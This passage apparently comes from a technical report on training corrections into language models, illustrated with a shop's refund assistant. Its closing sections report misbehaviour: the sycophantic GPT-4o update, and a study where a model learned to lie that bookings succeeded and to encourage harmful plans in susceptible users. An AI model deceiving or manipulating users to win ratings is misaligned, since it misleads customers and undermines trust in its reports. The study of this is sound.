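Training on the raw records achieved almost nothing. Ye and colleagues found something similar in mathematics. Putting old problems and answers in the prompt lowered accuracy from 75.1% to 70.5%, while putting in lessons drawn from them raised it to 77.4%. These results favour the shop's approach of first turning edits into a written rule and then training that rule into the weights.

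The lessons also worked best for the model that had produced them. A model with 1.7 billion weights won 31.1% of its Frozen Lake games after training on its own lessons, and 22.7% after training on a larger model's lessons. If the shop switches models, it may do better to collect the new model's mistakes than to train it on the old model's lessons.

Errors in the lessons go into the weights as well. One Frozen Lake lesson printed by Ye and colleagues calls the letter H a wall, although it marks a hole. The mistake does little damage because the player should avoid both, and anyone who reads the list can correct it. After training, nobody could find it by reading the weights, so the shop should have staff check every lesson before training.

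Dong and colleagues tested only a few rounds, on two games that give clear feedback about what went wrong. A support conversation may provide no such feedback, since a customer who has received a false approval may thank the assistant. The loop could then record "Approving refunds quickly pleases customers" and train it into the model's weights.

### Keeping a separate adapter for each instruction

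If the shop trains each new batch of rules into the same adapter, later batches may overwrite earlier ones. *Context Distillation as Latent Memory Management* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead distils each text into its own adapter and chooses among the adapters when a question arrives. The shop could then withdraw the refund correction by deleting the adapter that holds it.

The choice has three stages. A search program first finds the few texts most similar to the question. A small trained network then picks one of their adapters. Finally, the system checks how certain the model is about the first token of its answer with that adapter switched on. It measures this by the entropy,

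$$H=-\sum_v p(v)\log p(v),$$

which is low when one token has nearly all the probability. For two tokens at 0.95 and 0.05, $H$ is about 0.20, and at 0.5 and 0.5 it is 0.69. If $H$ is above a set limit, the system switches the adapter off and lets the original model answer. The check is cheap because the original model reads the question only once, and the adapter affects only the answer.

The researchers tested this with questions about stories and encyclopedia articles, not with rules of conduct. The next table shows how much the answers about the articles overlapped with the correct answers, on a scale from 0 to 100.

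| Method | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No text and no adapter | 9.6 | 22.0 |
| Same adapter trained on one text after another (best of three methods) | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| Separate adapters, system picks one of three | 43.1 | 46.6 |
| Separate adapters, right one supplied | 50.1 | 57.0 |
| Search program puts three texts in the prompt | 42.6 | 72.2 |
| Right text supplied in the prompt | 57.7 | 85.4 |

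Training one text after another into the same adapter left both models worse than no training. Training a separate adapter for each text avoided this. But the larger model did much better when it could read the texts than when it used adapters, even if the system supplied the right one. So for a capable model, distilling facts into adapters loses a lot of information. The gap might be smaller for a one-sentence refund rule, which contains far less information.

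As with skills, the system also has to detect when an adapter is needed. On general-knowledge questions that needed no adapter, the 7-billion-weight model answered 85.2% correctly by itself and 72.4% when the system always switched one on. With the smaller model, the entropy check recovered most of the loss: accuracy was 47.8% with no adapter, 37.3% with one always on and 45.6% with the check. It is doubtful that the same check would work for the refund rule. Certainty about the first token can indicate that an adapter contains the answer to a factual question, but an assistant can also be very certain of the first token when it begins "Your refund is approved". Zheng and colleagues also pick only one adapter at a time, while a customer's message may require both the refund rule and the rule about reply times.

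### Learning directly from a follow-up message

All these methods start from a written text. A customer or employee who objects to a reply has already written one, so inferring a rule may be unnecessary. Ye and colleagues cite several methods from 2026 in which a model teaches itself after seeing extra information, such as a correct solution, a demonstration or feedback from the environment. The objection could serve as that feedback.

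Suppose the assistant writes "Your refund is approved" and an employee responds, "Only staff can approve refunds." The program would put this message into the teacher's input and have the teacher score the original reply again, token by token. If $o$ is the message, the change for token $y_t$ is

$$a_t=\log\pi_0(y_t\mid x,o,y_{<t})-\log\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}).$$

If the probability of "approved" falls from 0.6 to 0.05, $a_t$ is about −2.5. If the probability of "refund" falls from 0.90 to 0.88, $a_t$ is only about −0.02. Training would therefore mainly change "approved", the word the employee objected to, even though she never marked it. The student would write later replies without seeing such a message.

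A follow-up message often contains information the assistant couldn't have had. If a customer replies, "I meant the blue kettle," the teacher will favour an answer about the blue kettle. A student trained on this may start guessing which product a customer means when it should ask. A customer's false claim that staff promised the refund by phone could also make the teacher more favourable to the approval.

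A filter like Don-Yehiya and colleagues' would have to remove such messages. The shop could begin with messages from employees, who know the refund policy, and use only those that would have been true before the customer's next message arrived, such as "Only staff can approve refunds."

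## What else changes when a correction is trained in

Every reply the assistant writes depends on the same weights, so training on refund conversations can also change its answers about parcels and exchanges. The most direct side effect is overgeneralisation, where the assistant applies the correction outside its scope. For example, it might send staff every message that mentions money.

### Training on replies that should stay the same

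Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024), in *RLVF*, present a method called C3PO, which turns one sentence of feedback into training data for both sides of its scope. For the refund rule, it would work like this:

1. A strong model (the researchers used GPT-4) lists kinds of conversation in which the rule might matter and writes requests that it should affect, such as "I want my money back for this kettle."
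2. The same model writes similar requests that the rule should not affect, such as "How long does a refund take?"
3. The program adds unrelated requests from an existing collection, such as "Do you ship to Norway?"
4. The assistant answers all of them without the rule. It then revises its answers to the refund requests so that they follow the rule.
5. Training uses DPO to favour the revised answers over the originals, and has the assistant imitate its own unchanged answers to everything else.

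In the notation used earlier, C3PO maximises

$$L_{\text{prefer}}(\text{refund requests})+\lambda_1 L_{\text{imitate}}(\text{unrelated})+\lambda_2 L_{\text{imitate}}(\text{similar}),$$

where $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set how strongly training protects the old behaviour. The two imitation terms have almost no effect at first, because the assistant already writes those answers. Once the refund training begins to change the answer about Norway, they pull it back.

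Stephan and colleagues tested C3PO on 100 pieces of feedback with Mistral-7B. For prompts where the feedback applies, the score measures how much better the replies followed it than the original model's did, with a maximum of 1. For prompts where it doesn't apply, the score measures how far the replies moved in either direction, so 0 is ideal.

| Method | Within scope | Outside scope |
|---|---|---|
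| Feedback in the prompt | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| Feedback in the prompt, model first reasons about whether it applies | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Imitating the revised answers | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| Imitating the revised and the unchanged answers | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| DPO on the revised answers only | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| C3PO | 0.56 | 0.15 |

DPO on its own changed the replies outside the scope more than it improved those inside it. Putting the feedback in the prompt worked best within the scope, but it also changed many other replies. If both scores count equally, C3PO does best overall. The prompt would do better only if following the feedback mattered about three times as much as leaving other replies alone, which may well be true for false approvals. The comparison used a small, old model, and GPT-4 both wrote the test requests and judged most of the replies.

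C3PO preserves whatever the assistant did before, including its mistakes. If only staff may approve exchanges but GPT-4 treats exchange requests as outside the rule, training will preserve the assistant's false approvals of exchanges. An employee should therefore read a sample of the similar requests before training starts. Preserving the old behaviour too strictly can also weaken the correction. When the researchers made the model match the original's full token probabilities outside the feedback's scope, it followed the feedback much less well within that scope.

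Later work supports protecting the old behaviour. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) studied four behaviours that two models learned under a fixed context. The further that context was from the model's default persona, the less the behaviour spread to other contexts. This distance predicts which contexts will confine a behaviour more, but not how far the behaviour will spread. Preserving the default behaviour during training also limited this spread. The shop could keep the rest of its support prompt while it trains in the refund rule, though this may not help much if the support assistant behaves almost like the default model.

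A model can also learn a wrong rule if its training data contains only cases where the old behaviour was wrong. *When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?* (2026) describes a model with a planted false belief about counting the numbers in a list up to a limit. Every correction it received amounted to "also count the number equal to the limit." The model then increasingly also counted the next larger number on lists that didn't contain the limit. Its rate of overcounting rose from 0.01 to 0.24 in one run and to 0.18 in another. The refund data would have the same gap if every training conversation took place before staff had decided on the refund. The assistant could learn to pass on every refund message, even when staff had already approved the refund. The training set therefore also needs orders with an approval on record, even though the assistant already handled those correctly.

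### Why a model forgets less when it trains on its own replies

Forgetting can affect abilities that have nothing to do with refunds. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared imitation with GRPO, in which a model writes several answers to each question and training favours the better ones. They trained a 3-billion-weight Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry or software tool use, with dozens of settings for each method, and tested it on unrelated benchmarks. As the model improved at the new task, its benchmark scores hardly changed with GRPO but fell with imitation. In mathematics, even a small gain from imitation came with a sharp drop in those scores.

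*Retaining by Doing* (2025) found the same difference across datasets, model families and sizes. It also found that models forgot less when imitation used a lower learning rate, which changes the weights less at each training step. But they didn't become as good at the new task, even after more passes through the data.

The reason appears to be that many different replies can be correct, and some are much closer than others to what the model would write anyway. Suppose the assistant answers a refund request in one of three ways:

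| | "Your refund is approved" | "I have passed your request on" | "Our staff will look at it" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original assistant | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Trained on its own correct replies | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Trained to imitate an employee | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Both trained assistants are always right. The one trained on its own replies keeps the two correct wordings in their old proportion of three to one. Its KL divergence from the original assistant is $\log(1/0.4)$, or 0.92 nats, the smallest possible for an assistant that never gives a false approval. The employee in the example always uses the wording that the original assistant used least, so imitating her gives a divergence of $\log(1/0.1)$, or 2.30 nats.

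Shenfeld and colleagues found that this divergence, measured only on inputs from the new task, predicts how much a model forgets elsewhere. They examined the relationship most closely in a small network that sorted images of digits into even and odd. Any even digit counted as a correct answer for an even image, so the network could be right in many ways. The divergence explained 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about pictures of clothing, and 71% of the variation in forgetting in the language models. The size of the weight change explained only 34% to 58% in the small network, depending on the measure. The shop could therefore compare its old and new models on refund requests for an early warning of damage in areas it hasn't thought to test, although nobody knows whether the relationship holds for the largest models.

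Whether imitation does harm depends on which answers the model imitates. When the researchers calculated the correct labels closest to the small network's original predictions and trained it to imitate those, it forgot even less than with reinforcement learning. In another comparison, a model trained only on its own correct answers did about as well as one trained with GRPO, while a model trained on outside answers, both right and wrong, behaved like the imitation models. The shop could apply this without a full reinforcement learning system by having the assistant answer refund requests, training it on the replies that pass the refund tests, and repeating the process with the updated assistant. This works only if the assistant already gets some refund requests right.

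*CRISP* (2026), which used context distillation to train in an instruction to be concise, derives a limit on how far the trained model drifts from the original:

$$\text{average change}\le\sqrt{\varepsilon/2}+\text{average of }\gamma(x).$$

Here $\gamma(x)$ is the gap between the original model's replies to $x$ with and without the instruction, on a scale from 0 to 1, and $\varepsilon$ is the KL divergence between student and teacher that remains after training. Suppose the refund rule produces a gap of 0.6 in the 3% of conversations about refunds and none elsewhere, so $\gamma$ averages 0.018. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.02, the first term is 0.1 and the limit is about 0.118. Most of the change that the limit allows then comes from imperfect training and could occur in any conversation, so the tests outside the scope are still needed even when the training loss is low.

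### Using an employee's edit as a demonstration

Employees write the shop's edits, so the edited replies are not the assistant's own. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to use such texts without training the model to imitate them. The teacher is the same model, but its prompt also includes an expert's answer to the question and a request to respond in its own words. Training then works much as in OPCD. In the shop, the employee's edited reply would serve as the expert's answer.

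In self-distillation, the teacher is the model itself with a demonstration in its prompt, and it stays closer to the original model than a model trained to imitate demonstrations does. On the tool-use task, Qwen2.5-7B solved 42% of the problems by itself and all of them with a demonstration. The prompted model diverged from the unprompted one by 0.68 nats, compared with 1.26 for the model trained by imitation. When the researchers trained one model on three skills in turn, it kept the earlier skills under self-distillation, but under imitation it lost each skill as training on the next began.

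In the same study, when a reasoning model was trained to imitate short medical answers, its average output fell from 4,612 to 3,273 tokens and its accuracy fell from 31.2% to 23.5%. With self-distillation on the same data, it still wrote 4,180 tokens on average, and its accuracy rose to 43.7%. The side effect of imitation matters for customer support because an employee's edit contains a finished reply but none of the reasoning behind it.

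Self-distillation needs a model that can learn from a demonstration in its prompt. On the chemistry questions, a model with 3 billion weights did worse with self-distillation than with imitation, while models with 7 and 14 billion weights did four and seven points better, respectively. Self-distillation took about four times as long to train as imitation. Some models trained this way also began replies with phrases such as "Based on the text...", although their prompts contained no such text. The researchers suppressed this by ignoring the first few tokens of each reply during training. A refund assistant that wrote "Following the example, I have passed on your request" would need the same fix.

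### When self-distillation falls short

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found in *Denser ≠ Better* that self-distillation can cause severe forgetting. They used it to train models on mathematics, science, tool use and programming in turn, giving the teacher extra information such as a correct solution. The first round raised the score on competition mathematics from 32.7% to 56.4%, compared with 44.7% for GRPO. After the other three rounds, it had fallen to 34.4%, and the tool-use score was 9.9%, down from 48.9% before any training. Models trained with GRPO ended above their starting scores in every category. When the teacher's weights followed the student's too quickly, the self-distilled model collapsed completely.

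The model in Shenfeld and colleagues' study kept its three skills through a similar sequence, but the two studies used different tasks and gave their teachers different information, so it isn't clear which difference mattered. Wang and colleagues point out that a teacher may steer the student toward one line of reasoning or format even when many others are equally correct. The student then moves further from the original model than the task requires, even though it trains on its own replies.

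They also found that the largest losses were on tasks moderately similar to the training task. After training on mathematics, the score on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, fell from 62.9% to 58.7%, while scores on very similar and very different tasks mostly improved. If corrections behave the same way, the refund training is more likely to damage answers about exchanges and discounts than answers about shipping to Norway, so the shop should write most of its extra tests for topics close to refunds.

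Corrections also often contradict the model's default behaviour, and self-distillation works less well in those cases. Zuin, Huet and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Self-Distillation*, ran 1,200 training runs on two models and five tasks. Two of the tasks reversed a familiar rule, for example by requiring arithmetic in base nine. On those two tasks, training on the teacher's replies raised accuracy by a median of 8 points more than training on the student's own replies, and forgetting differed by less than a point. The student's replies stayed close to its old behaviour, so the teacher had few chances to demonstrate the new behaviour.

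Plain imitation learned the new task best in most of Zuin and colleagues' comparisons, but it lowered general benchmark scores by 3 to 21 points. Most forms of self-distillation caused less forgetting than imitation did at the same level of learning. The refund rule probably lies between their ordinary and contradictory tasks. If the assistant already passes on a third of refund requests correctly, training can reinforce its own correct replies. If it almost never does, the shop should start with the teacher's replies.

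### Weakened refusals and changes of character

Training can also weaken safety behaviour that the supplier built into the model. In 2023, Qi and colleagues reported that fine-tuning a chat model on harmless instructions could make it refuse fewer dangerous requests. *Learning When to Withdraw* (2026) also notes that fine-tuning can damage safety behaviour outside the trained task, and cautions that a change in outputs doesn't prove the underlying ability has gone.

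The order of training may contribute to forgetting. Suppliers usually train a model by imitation first, then by reinforcement learning. According to *Mitigating Forgetting Between Supervised and Reinforcement Learning Yields Stronger Reasoners* (2025), reversing that order causes substantial losses, possibly because imitation makes larger changes to the weights and overwrites those made by reinforcement learning. A company that trains a model to imitate its employees' edits also puts imitation last. But the explanation is only a hypothesis about reasoning ability, and it fits poorly with the finding in *RL's Razor* that the size of the weight change predicts forgetting only weakly.

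The refund rule teaches the assistant restraint, so training on it seems less likely to weaken refusals than training on a batch of edits that make the assistant more accommodating. Before and after every training run, the shop can test for weakened refusals with requests that the assistant should refuse, such as "What is the address of the customer who ordered before me?"

Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that models fine-tuned to write insecure code, without warning the user, also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found that training on insecure code produced significant misalignment in 28% of the combinations of model and training run. The misalignment appeared after 93% of the training on average, and stopping earlier avoided it in 71% of cases. Training on reckless medical advice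 produced misalignment in all 12 models, after 39% of the training on average, and no earlier stopping point avoided it while keeping at least 90% of the performance on the trained task.

The medical result is less alarming than it looks, because a model may count as misaligned partly for doing what it was trained to do. The study attributes the result to the close connection between the training data and the behaviour it measured. A fall in truthfulness on a separate benchmark, which occurred in 7 of the 12 medical models, is better evidence of a wider change.

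Ordinary corrections are unlikely to cause the same effect, because these experiments trained models on harmful outputs, whereas an employee's edit replaces a false statement with a true one. The shop would be more likely to cause it by training the assistant to imitate the whole log, which in the earlier example contained 180 uncorrected false approvals. The assistant would then learn to give customers false assurances. It is unknown whether this would also make it less honest about other matters, but the false assurances are reason enough to leave those replies out.

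### Editing a single fact in the weights

If the correction is a single fact, the shop could try to change only the weights that produce it. In Stanford HAI's *How Do We Fix and Update Large Language Models?* (2023), Eric Mitchell describes MEND, a method he helped develop. Ordinary training calculates a gradient, which specifies how to adjust every weight to make the right answer more likely. MEND represents this gradient in a compact form and filters it so that the edit changes only the weights that matter for the fact. It made reliable edits in a model with more than 10 billion weights.

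ROME, another method from the same period, treats a block of weights $W$ as a lookup table. The model represents the subject of a fact as a list of numbers $k$, and multiplying by $W$ gives a second list, $Wk$, from which later layers produce the answer. To replace the answer with one that corresponds to $v$, a simplified version of the edit is

$$W'=W+\frac{(v-Wk)\,k^{\top}}{k^{\top}k}.$$

Multiplying $W'$ by $k$ gives exactly $v$. For a different subject with vector $m$, the output changes by the fraction $k^{\top}m/k^{\top}k$ of the full edit, which is zero if $k$ and $m$ are orthogonal. The actual method also uses the model's typical inputs to keep this overlap small, and MEMIT extends it to thousands of facts by spreading the changes over several layers.

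Small overlaps still add up over many edits. If each of 1,000 edits overlaps with an unrelated fact by 0.01, and the edits point in random directions, their combined effect on that fact is about $0.01\times\sqrt{1000}$, or 0.32 of a full edit. Mitchell reports a similar problem with MEND, whose edits start to conflict when a model receives many of them.

An edited model may also fail to draw conclusions from the new fact. In Mitchell's example, a model learns that Rishi Sunak is the British prime minister but may still name Boris Johnson's children when asked about the prime minister's children. If the shop's assistant is edited to say that staff reply within five working days, it might still tell a customer who writes on Monday to expect an answer by Wednesday.

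Early tests made editing look more reliable than it was. *The Mirage of Model Editing*, published in 2025, found that success fell sharply when edited models wrote their answers unaided. Earlier evaluations had often given the model the correct answer's preceding tokens at each step, so an early mistake couldn't affect the rest of the answer. The 27-billion-weight model that improved by editing its own weights is a more promising recent case, but better accuracy on practice problems doesn't show that a model can keep thousands of separate facts consistent.

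Mitchell's group also developed SERAC, which leaves the model's weights alone and stores corrections in a separate list that the system consults when the topic comes up. Mitchell says that 10,000 corrections get mixed up less in such a list than in the weights, and that the system handles their consequences somewhat better. The file that the refund skill already reads does the same job for the shop's reply times.

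### Undoing a trained correction

Removing an adapter restores the original model exactly if the shop has kept the adapter separate from the original weights. In a common type of adapter called LoRA, a block of weights $W$ stays fixed and training adds the product of two much smaller blocks, $BA$. The model uses $W+BA$ with the adapter, so removing it leaves $W$. If the shop has merged $W$ and $BA$ into one block to simplify deployment, it needs a saved copy of $W$ or of the adapter to separate them. After removing the adapter, the shop has to put the refund rule back into the prompt, as with any return to old weights.

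Zheng and colleagues' system switches on only one adapter at a time, but a model can also use several at once. Stephan and colleagues trained adapters for two pieces of feedback independently and simply added them together:

$$W'=W+B_1A_1+B_2A_2.$$

Across ten such pairs, the model followed both pieces of feedback about as well as with a single adapter, and its behaviour outside their scope didn't change further. *vSFT* (2026) trains a second network to produce a new adapter for each failed task directly from written feedback. It also tried a single adapted model for all tasks, which substantially outperformed its baseline of one attempt. A single model would make the shop's corrections easier to deploy but harder to withdraw one at a time.

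Tests on ten pairs are weak evidence that fifty corrections will work together. The adapters' changes add up inside each block of weights, but the model's later calculations aren't simple sums, so two adapters that work alone can interfere when they act on the same conversation. For example, a customer who wants to exchange one item and get a refund for another would need both corrections at once.

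Corrections trained one after another are harder to separate. Suppose the assistant forwards an exchange request, instead of approving it, only when an internal score reaches 4. Earlier training on refunds raised this score from 0 to 3 because the two kinds of request are similar. The later exchange training therefore adds only 1. If the shop then subtracts the refund update, the score for exchanges falls to 1 and the assistant starts approving them again. The exchange update hasn't changed, but it was trained with the refund update in place and is too small without it. The same can happen with full weight updates and with successive edits to single facts.

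The shop can also undo part of an update. Wang and colleagues averaged the weights from before and after training on mathematics:

$$W_s=(1-s)W_{\text{old}}+sW_{\text{new}},\qquad s=0.5.$$

Averaging raised the GPQA score from 58.7% to 62.3%, close to the original 62.9%. A variant that kept only the strongest directions of the change retained much of the gain in competition mathematics, scoring 50.2% compared with 56.4% for the full update. Averaging suits a skill that can be slightly weakened without harm. For the refund rule, a half-strength correction could bring back some of the false approvals, and if several corrections were trained in, averaging can't select which ones to weaken.

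Retraining without the unwanted correction avoids these problems, but the shop can do this only if it has kept the last weights saved before that correction, the training data for each correction, and a record of the order in which it trained them.

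## Combining corrections from many users

When a hundred employees edit replies, the shop has to decide whose edits should change what other people see. An employee who shortens a refund reply may be fixing a fault or following her own taste, and the edit looks the same either way.

### Who a correction applies to

| Applies to | Example | Who can approve it | Where to store it |
|---|---|---|---|
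| One employee | "Draft my replies without a greeting." | The employee | A profile, meaning text that the product copies only into her own inputs |
| A team | "Quote prices to business customers without tax." | The team's manager | A skill or the team's system prompt |
| Everyone | "Only staff can approve refunds." | Whoever is responsible for refund policy | The shared system prompt, a shared skill or the weights |

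Corrections that affect more people should require stricter approval. An employee can try out a personal preference immediately and propose it to her team later.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues name two ways to misjudge the scope of a correction. False universality means applying one person's taste, such as a preference for bullet points, to everyone. Missed universality means treating an objective error, such as wrong arithmetic, as a matter of taste. If the shop saved the refund rule only in one employee's profile, the assistant would keep approving refunds for other employees' customers.

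One edit can also need several approvals. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes three roles for people whose judgements train a model: extending the designers' judgement, supplying evidence, or having the authority to decide. Coyne recommends splitting judgements into dimensions and choosing a role for each. In the refund edit, the handover applies company policy, so the employee is extending management's judgement. The two-day deadline is evidence about how fast staff work, which the shop can check. The shop might give employees authority over the tone.

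Personal and shared preferences usually overlap. *Learning Personalized Memory Gating from Delayed One-Sided Feedback* (2026) tested classifiers that predict which stored facts about a user will be useful later. For each of 20 users, a classifier trained only on the other 19 scored 0.622 on one dataset and 0.665 on another (chance is 0.5). Classifiers trained on the user's own facts did clearly better. A new employee's profile could therefore start from the shared settings and adapt to her edits.

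### Seventy employees against thirty

Suppose the assistant drafts a 40-word refund reply. Of 100 employees who edit it, 70 cut it to 20 words and 30 extend it to 80. The model's input doesn't identify which employee will read the draft.

A model that imitates all the edits perfectly writes the short reply 70% of the time and the long one 30% of the time, at random. Its reply is the wrong length for the employee in 42% of cases ($0.7\times0.3+0.3\times0.7$). A model that always writes the short reply would get the length wrong in only 30%.

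DPO produces a different result. If the shop asks all 100 employees to choose between the two versions and trains on their choices, the DPO objective is highest when

$$\sigma\bigl(\beta\,[r(\text{short})-r(\text{long})]\bigr)=0.7.$$

With $\beta=0.1$, the difference in brackets is $10\log(7/3)$, or about 8.5, so training multiplies the odds of the short reply over the long one by about 4,800. If both were equally likely at the start, the model ends up writing the short reply 99.98% of the time, and the 30 employees have almost no influence on the result. Training the model to minimize the amount of editing also favours the majority. If the versions differ only by deleted or added words, the short reply needs 18 words of editing on average, the original 26 and the long reply 42.

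*From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) reports that training on pooled judgements gives a model the same reward for a decisive choice whether or not people largely agree. It argues for publishing each person's judgements, as an update to the HelpSteer2 dataset does. The dataset's original release gave only the average of five scores.

Another reason the shop needs to know who made each edit is that some users may edit more often than others. If each of the 30 makes five edits and each of the 70 makes one, the log contains 150 long replies and 70 short ones, so the minority's edits outnumber the majority's. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes conditions under which the best single model is the one with the highest average reward across types of user. Finding that model may require knowing who gave each judgement, which developers often haven't recorded.

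### Profiles, conditions and decisions

The employees may agree with each other and be editing replies for different settings. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that people may want a cautious answer in safety-critical work and dislike the same answer in casual conversation. If 65 of the 70 short edits come from live chat and 27 of the 30 long ones from email, the shop can write "Keep refund replies short in chat and explain the next steps in email." This instruction fits 92 of the 100 edits, and the assistant doesn't need to know who is reading.

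If employees still differ within the same channel, profiles can help, but only when the assistant drafts replies for a particular employee. When it writes directly to a customer, no employee's profile applies.

A line of text can store a user's preferred response length. Building preferences into a model is harder because each person supplies so little data. According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), this makes fitting a separate model for each user infeasible. Researchers instead train a reward model for each group of users, or describe each user by a few numbers estimated from a handful of choices. *PersonaEdit* (2026) warns that keeping separately edited weights for each user may make it harder to undo edits and protect privacy, and that repeated edits may interfere with each other.

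Other conflicts need a decision by the organisation. If 70 employees left false approvals unedited because customers liked them, the refund policy would still apply. To decide how long replies to customers should be, the shop could test which length leads to fewer follow-up questions, since that is better evidence than a staff vote.

The interface can make such decisions easier or harder. *Constraining Participation* (2024) found that ChatGPT's feedback features collected individual reactions, discouraged discussion among users and didn't let them change their feedback. The shop could instead show employees both versions of a disputed reply, let them comment and revise their feedback, and record who made the final decision and why.

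It could also use a model to predict what each employee would prefer, but the predictions will be worse for some people than for others. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, studied how to allocate a limited number of human judgements. They gave priority to a chosen group and to people whom the simulated judgements represented badly. Training entirely on simulated judgements predicted preferences less well than training entirely on human ones, and human judgements on 20% of the comparisons then closed 75% to 86% of that gap.

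### Why approval differs from correctness

Even a reply that every user rates highly can be wrong, since customers may well be pleased with a false approval. Training on such ratings can make a model sycophantic, meaning it affirms what users believe or want to hear even when they are wrong.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain how this happens. In an idealised version of training, the new probability of a reply $y$ is proportional to

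$$\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{s\,R(y)},$$

where $\pi_0$ is the original model, $R$ is a reward learned from people's ratings and $s$ is the strength of the training. Suppose a customer asks, "So my refund is approved, right?" when nobody has decided. The assistant agrees 20% of the time and corrects the customer 80% of the time, and the reward is 1 for agreeing and 0 for correcting. With $s=1$, the share of agreeing replies rises to 40%, and with $s=3$ to 83%. If the original assistant almost never agreed, the same training would have much less effect.

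They also measured how often public reward models score agreeing with a user's mistake above correcting it. For each of many questions containing a mistake, they generated and scored 64 replies that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it. The agreeing replies scored higher on average on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. Choosing the highest-scoring of several replies increased agreement on those questions and reduced it on the rest, so learning from preferences can also make a model more willing to correct people.

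Shapira and colleagues suspect that the bias is strongest when people rate answers to their own questions, though they haven't tested this. If so, it would affect a customer's thumbs-up more than an employee's review of someone else's conversation. They also propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever a reply agrees with a false belief. In the example, a penalty of 1 would keep agreement at 20%. This requires detecting such replies reliably, which the shop can do for refunds by checking the order record.

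Ratings may not be the only cause of sycophancy. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) notes that earlier research found it in models before any preference training, although the result didn't hold for OpenAI's base models.

Experiments with people show the same gap between approval and accuracy. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) used different system prompts to make four assistants from GPT-5.4-mini, then had 200 people each discuss policy questions with one of them. The table shows three of the four assistants. Accuracy comes from a separate test in which a simulated user repeatedly challenged the answers, and the ratings are averages on a five-point scale.

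| Assistant | Accuracy under pressure | Respect | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Told to put accuracy before agreement | 81.9% | 3.66 | 3.76 |
| No special prompt | 59.6% | not given | 4.41 |
| Told to agree and validate | 8.7% | 4.47 | not given |

People rated the most accurate assistant significantly lower on both measures than each of the others. They didn't necessarily prefer wrong answers, because the discussions were about opinions and the prompts changed the assistant's tone as well as its willingness to agree. Warmer corrections might have received better ratings.

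Users' reactions also miss failures that the users can't see. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) trained small models every night on the day's conversations that a second model had classed as successes from the user's reaction. In customer service tasks where the simulated customer couldn't see whether the agent had done its job, the second model read the reactions correctly, but 80% of the conversations it selected were failures for which the customer had thanked the agent. Across 97 two-week runs on a shopping task, models trained on a larger share of failures tended to end up worse (rank correlation −0.81). The models had at most 1.7 billion weights, but a larger model would have the same problem if its customers couldn't see the order system.

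### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of user ratings contributing to a change in a widely used model is an update to GPT-4o, which then powered ChatGPT. OpenAI rolled out the update on April 24 and 25, 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model update that combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. OpenAI trained such updates by reinforcement learning with several reward signals, including whether answers were correct, safe and popular with users. One of the changes added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It said user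 ratings had probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect.

OpenAI's tests before release generally looked good. In an A/B test, which compares versions by giving them to different users, the small group with the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI chose the positive numbers over the testers' impressions and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

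The A/B test was a weak safeguard here because its measures included the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that OpenAI had added to training. If users reward flattery, a model that learned flattery from their ratings will also do well in a test that uses those ratings.

By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended. It changed the system prompt late that night to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began rolling back to the previous version of the model. The rollback took about 24 hours.

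OpenAI said in its earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. It also said a single default couldn't suit all of its 500 million weekly users. It promised several default personalities to choose from, ways for users to influence a conversation through immediate feedback, and research into broader, democratic input on the defaults.

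In its later account, OpenAI also promised changes to its release process. It would treat behaviour problems, including those of personality and reliability, as reasons to block a release even when A/B tests looked good. It would test for sycophancy, give more weight to expert testers' judgement, run a trial phase with volunteers in some cases, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

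Both accounts come from the company that made the mistake, and neither gives figures for how much each change contributed. The case shows that users can favor a model that is unfit for release, but not how much of the sycophancy came from ratings.

### Learning which users to mislead

An average can also hide harm to a small group. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the assistant tried to book a ticket and got an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the assistant admitted the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to talk them out of booking. An assistant that falsely tells customers their refunds are approved could earn good ratings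 in the same way.

In a therapy-like setting, some users had backgrounds suggesting they were easily convinced, and they rewarded the assistant for supporting harmful plans. Even when only 2% of users were like this, the model learned to encourage their plans while responding appropriately to everyone else.

The safeguards worked only partly. Adding safety examples barely reduced the behaviour, even when they made up as much as 75% of the training data. When a second model removed problematic conversations from the training data, the assistant stopped lying about bookings but learned to steer users away from booking. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change, and they never showed one when 2% of users were susceptible.

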